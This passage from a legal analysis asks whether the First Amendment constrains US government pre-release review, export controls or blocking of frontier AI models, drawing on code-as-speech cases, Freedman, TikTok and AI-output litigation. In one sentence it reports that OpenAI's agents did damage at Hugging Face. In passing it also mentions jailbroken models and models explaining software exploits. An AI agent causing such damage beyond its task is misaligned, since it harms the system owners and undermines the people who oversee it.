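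A developer could argue that a model contains the developer's own expression, because the developer decides through training what the model will say, what it will refuse and what tone it will use. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be its own speech, and training a model arguably involves similar choices. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, groups supporting the company told Judge Rita Lin that forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejected would be "classic compelled speech", according to SAN. Lin ruled for Anthropic on other grounds.

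Users have a separate claim that doesn't depend on whether a model or its developer is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American readers, not those of the foreign publishers. An American who lost access to Fable 5 in June could argue that the government had cut off information he had a right to receive. Mark and Scher (2025) support requiring government approval for frontier models, but in *Governing AI R&D* they called the rights of listeners perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting a model's output.

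The government's reasons for review strengthen the argument that holding back a model restricts protected speech. Officials worry about a model partly because of what it might tell someone, such as how to exploit a software flaw. When a rule applies because of what words communicate, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, which few rules survive, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

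The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) adds that American law normally punishes harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation, after it occurs. It notes that even the government's review of books by former national security officials, who accepted the review as a condition of their jobs, has caused years of disputes over delays.

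### What *Freedman* requires of a licensing scheme

The Supreme Court permits some licensing of speech. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court unanimously reversed his conviction and set out three required safeguards for film-licensing laws, none of which the June directive would have met.

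| Safeguard | The June directive |
|---|---|
| The censor must go to court and prove that it may suppress the film | Commerce acted by letter, so Anthropic had to apply for a licence or sue |
| Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, with a fixed limit | The letter had no end date; the controls lasted 18 days |
| The court must decide quickly | Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most judicial review |

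Getting a licence might not have been quick either. Agencies must resolve an export application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president has no deadline.

The directive came three days after Fable 5's launch, which makes it an unusual prior restraint. But it blocked every later answer to a foreign user, and an official told Axios that the administration had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

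Commerce would reply that Maryland's censors judged films by their content, while the department was controlling a technology. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city does not need the *Freedman* safeguards when it issues park permits without regard to what applicants plan to say. The city still needs clear standards, and applicants must be able to go to court. The directive would have been hard to defend even under this easier test, because "unacceptable risk" is a vague standard and a judge could have reviewed little beyond constitutional claims and claims that Commerce had plainly exceeded its power.

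All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers a model in the first place. The closest precedents concern computer code.

### Four older cases about code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department, which classified strong encryption as a munition at the time, told him he needed a licence. He sued, and a federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls that November, but Bernstein won again in court.

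In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him by two votes to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that Commerce's rules failed the *Freedman* test. The panel objected to the open-ended referral to the president and to the lack of judicial review. Both features are still part of export law.

The *Bernstein* ruling is no longer precedent, so it does not settle the legal status of code. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The Commerce Department loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and a trial judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

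The Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein would not settle whether weights are protected speech, even if it were still in force. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, since both instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn what the author thinks. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, because Bernstein's case involved only source code. Mark and Scher are therefore wrong to say that it declined to protect object code. Their comparison still fits most commercial weights, but it is weaker when a researcher publishes a model's weights alongside a paper so that other scientists can examine them, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do.

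Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce said he needed a licence for most of them, although he could freely export the same kind of code printed in a textbook. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Commerce had changed its rules by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. A training script for an AI model would probably qualify as speech under *Junger*, but the court did not consider anything like a file of weights.

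The government's position prevailed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it, not what a reader could learn from it.

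*Corley* is probably the most useful of these cases for a government that wants to restrict weights. A court could accept that weights contain some expression and still allow the restriction because of what the weights do. But Corley had broken a law passed by Congress, and the studios had to persuade a judge before Corley had to remove anything.

An earlier lawsuit, *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, arose after the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down files for 3D-printing guns while officials decided whether the files needed an export licence. That decision took about two years. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to grant the company a preliminary injunction, without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the files. It reasoned that copies would stay online forever if the company posted the files during the lawsuit and later lost,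 whereas the company's loss would be only temporary if it waited and won. Judge Edith Jones dissented and called the government's action a prior restraint. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

That reasoning applies directly to open weights, which a developer can't recall either, but poorly to remote use. If a judge had let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running in June and the company had then lost the case, it could have switched the model off the same day.

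The four cases don't much help the developer of a closed model, because Bernstein, Junger, Corley and Defense Distributed all wanted to share their files. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's code and weights private and sells the model's answers, so its free-speech claim has to rest mainly on those answers.

### The Third Circuit's new test

The law on code became less favourable to developers this year. New Jersey had made it a crime to give digital instructions for 3D-printing guns to anyone without a gun manufacturer's licence, and Defense Distributed sued again. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel that some computer code falls under the First Amendment, but that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use does not". The company lost because it did not explain in its complaint how people used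 its files to express anything. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it had refused.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling also improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for code that judges consider expressive. Under this approach, a developer challenging a restriction on weights would have to show that people use them to communicate. A university laboratory might be able to show this. It would be harder for a company that sells access to a coding assistant, though the company could still argue that the assistant's answers are speech.

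Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the federal appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed, 2026). The company filed its petition on 10 August, and New Jersey's response was due on 11 September, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court is not known to have acted on the petition. If it takes the case, its ruling could matter more for open models than all the older code cases.

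### Controls on what a model does

The government's best argument is that it reviews models for the actions they can take. A frontier model can search a network, write an attack program and run it, and OpenAI's agents did damage at Hugging Face in July. A law against hacking does not restrict speech merely because hackers type commands.

If a court agreed, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Protecting power stations from hackers is an important interest, but the June directive would have been vulnerable on the second requirement because it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for any purpose, including homework and contract drafting.

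Courts also defer more to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, including that of some 170 million American users. But they applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, regardless of what users posted. They accepted Congress's prediction of the danger.

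*TikTok* concerned an online service, so it is a better guide to remote use than the code cases are. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it was reviewing a statute that Congress had passed after years of concern about the app. Lutnick, by contrast, acted alone, and his letter gave little explanation.

The TikTok reasoning also fits AI models imperfectly, because it relied on data collection, which has nothing to do with what a video says, while a jailbroken model may be dangerous because of what it writes. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a closer precedent. American groups wanted to teach foreign terrorist organisations to resolve disputes peacefully, which federal law banned. The Supreme Court accepted that the ban restricted their speech because of its content, and reviewed it more strictly, but deferred to the government's judgment about terrorism and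 upheld it. A developer could therefore persuade a court that a model's answers are speech and still lose the case.

### How courts have treated AI output

The best-known ruling on AI output came in May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs a service where people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. Judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the lawsuit go ahead. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

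This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and she left the company free to try again with more evidence. No appeals court will rule on it, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Other judges have decided cases about AI output without settling whether the First Amendment protects it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him, partly because the host could not prove the level of fault that the First Amendment requires. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law on deceptive election deepfakes after a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an AI-generated voice sued.

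The deepfake case supports Mark and Scher's view that courts will protect AI output as the speech of the person who uses the tool. Such protection would make it legally risky to restrict what users publish, but it wouldn't settle whether the government may keep the tool from them. No federal appeals court is known to have decided whether a model's answers are themselves protected speech.

### SpaceXAI and compelled disclosure

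The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was called xAI until this year, is challenging a California law, Assembly Bill 2013, on that ground. The law requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Anthropic and OpenAI have already posted theirs, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

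The company sued on 29 December 2025. It also argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues.

The result depends heavily on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when the government dictates what someone must say.
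- ***Central Hudson* review** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the easiest to pass. It covers purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures that reasonably relate to the government's interest and aren't too burdensome.

Bernal chose the *Central Hudson* test. According to an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. But he said it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary, and that the company could still win.

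On appeal, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, backed the state. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). No decision is known as of early December.

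If the judges still applied strict scrutiny to factual disclosures in general, the ruling could threaten the safety-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned. The ruling would bind federal courts only in the western states, but many frontier developers are headquartered there.

A federal law requiring developers to hand over test results would then need a very strong justification. It would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it asked for facts, such as how often a model completed a hacking task. A requirement to assess whether the model is dangerous would be harder to defend. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required companies to give opinions about harmful content.

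Keeping the results confidential might not solve the problem. Those reports on children were for state officials, and the court still treated them as compelled speech. Bernal's reasoning would also help the government less, because a secret report to the NSA doesn't help a customer choose a model. The government would have to argue that companies routinely give regulators confidential information, about drug trials and bank accounts, for example, and nobody calls it a speech violation. That argument would probably succeed for raw test scores unless the Ninth Circuit rules very broadly.

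### Consent, compulsory tests and a power to block

**Review by consent** carries the least constitutional risk, unless officials obtained the consent through threats. A developer may decide when to release its own model, and users normally can't force it to release sooner. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together already amount to a licensing system. If a court agreed, it would judge the framework as a power to block releases.

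**A compulsory test without a veto** is riskier, but Congress could probably design one that survives a court challenge. Senator Mark Warner's bill comes close, because its 21-day minimum wait for NSA testing is short and doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Handing over a model also resembles making a statement less than writing a report does, but the developer might object that the government was taking its trade secrets.

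The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it would forbid release by any developer that did not take part, and it sets no deadline for finishing the tests. If officials could keep asking for more material, they could delay a model indefinitely without rejecting it. Freedman was convicted for refusing to submit a film that the censors would have approved, so a developer wouldn't need to show that its model had failed a test in order to challenge the law.

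**A power to block** a release carries the greatest First Amendment risk, and the procedure would matter most. A FRONTIER Act emergency order would have a written standard and a time limit, which the June directive lacked. But the commerce secretary could keep a provisional order in force for up to 45 days before a court could review most objections to it. Under Anthropic's strictest proposal, the agency would have to sue before restricting a model, which is much closer to what *Freedman* requires.

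Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if it has adequate procedures. They are less confident that courts would accept classifying AI research, because a ban on publishing a scientific paper is much closer to the Pentagon Papers case. The institute hosting a version of their work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

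The legal risk also depends on what the government blocks. An order to suspend a paid online service would be the easiest to defend as regulation of a product, provided it didn't target particular ideas. An order against publishing weights would look more like a traditional prior restraint, especially if a researcher wanted to publish them. But the government also has the strongest reason to act before release in that case, because it can't stop the weights from spreading once they are published.
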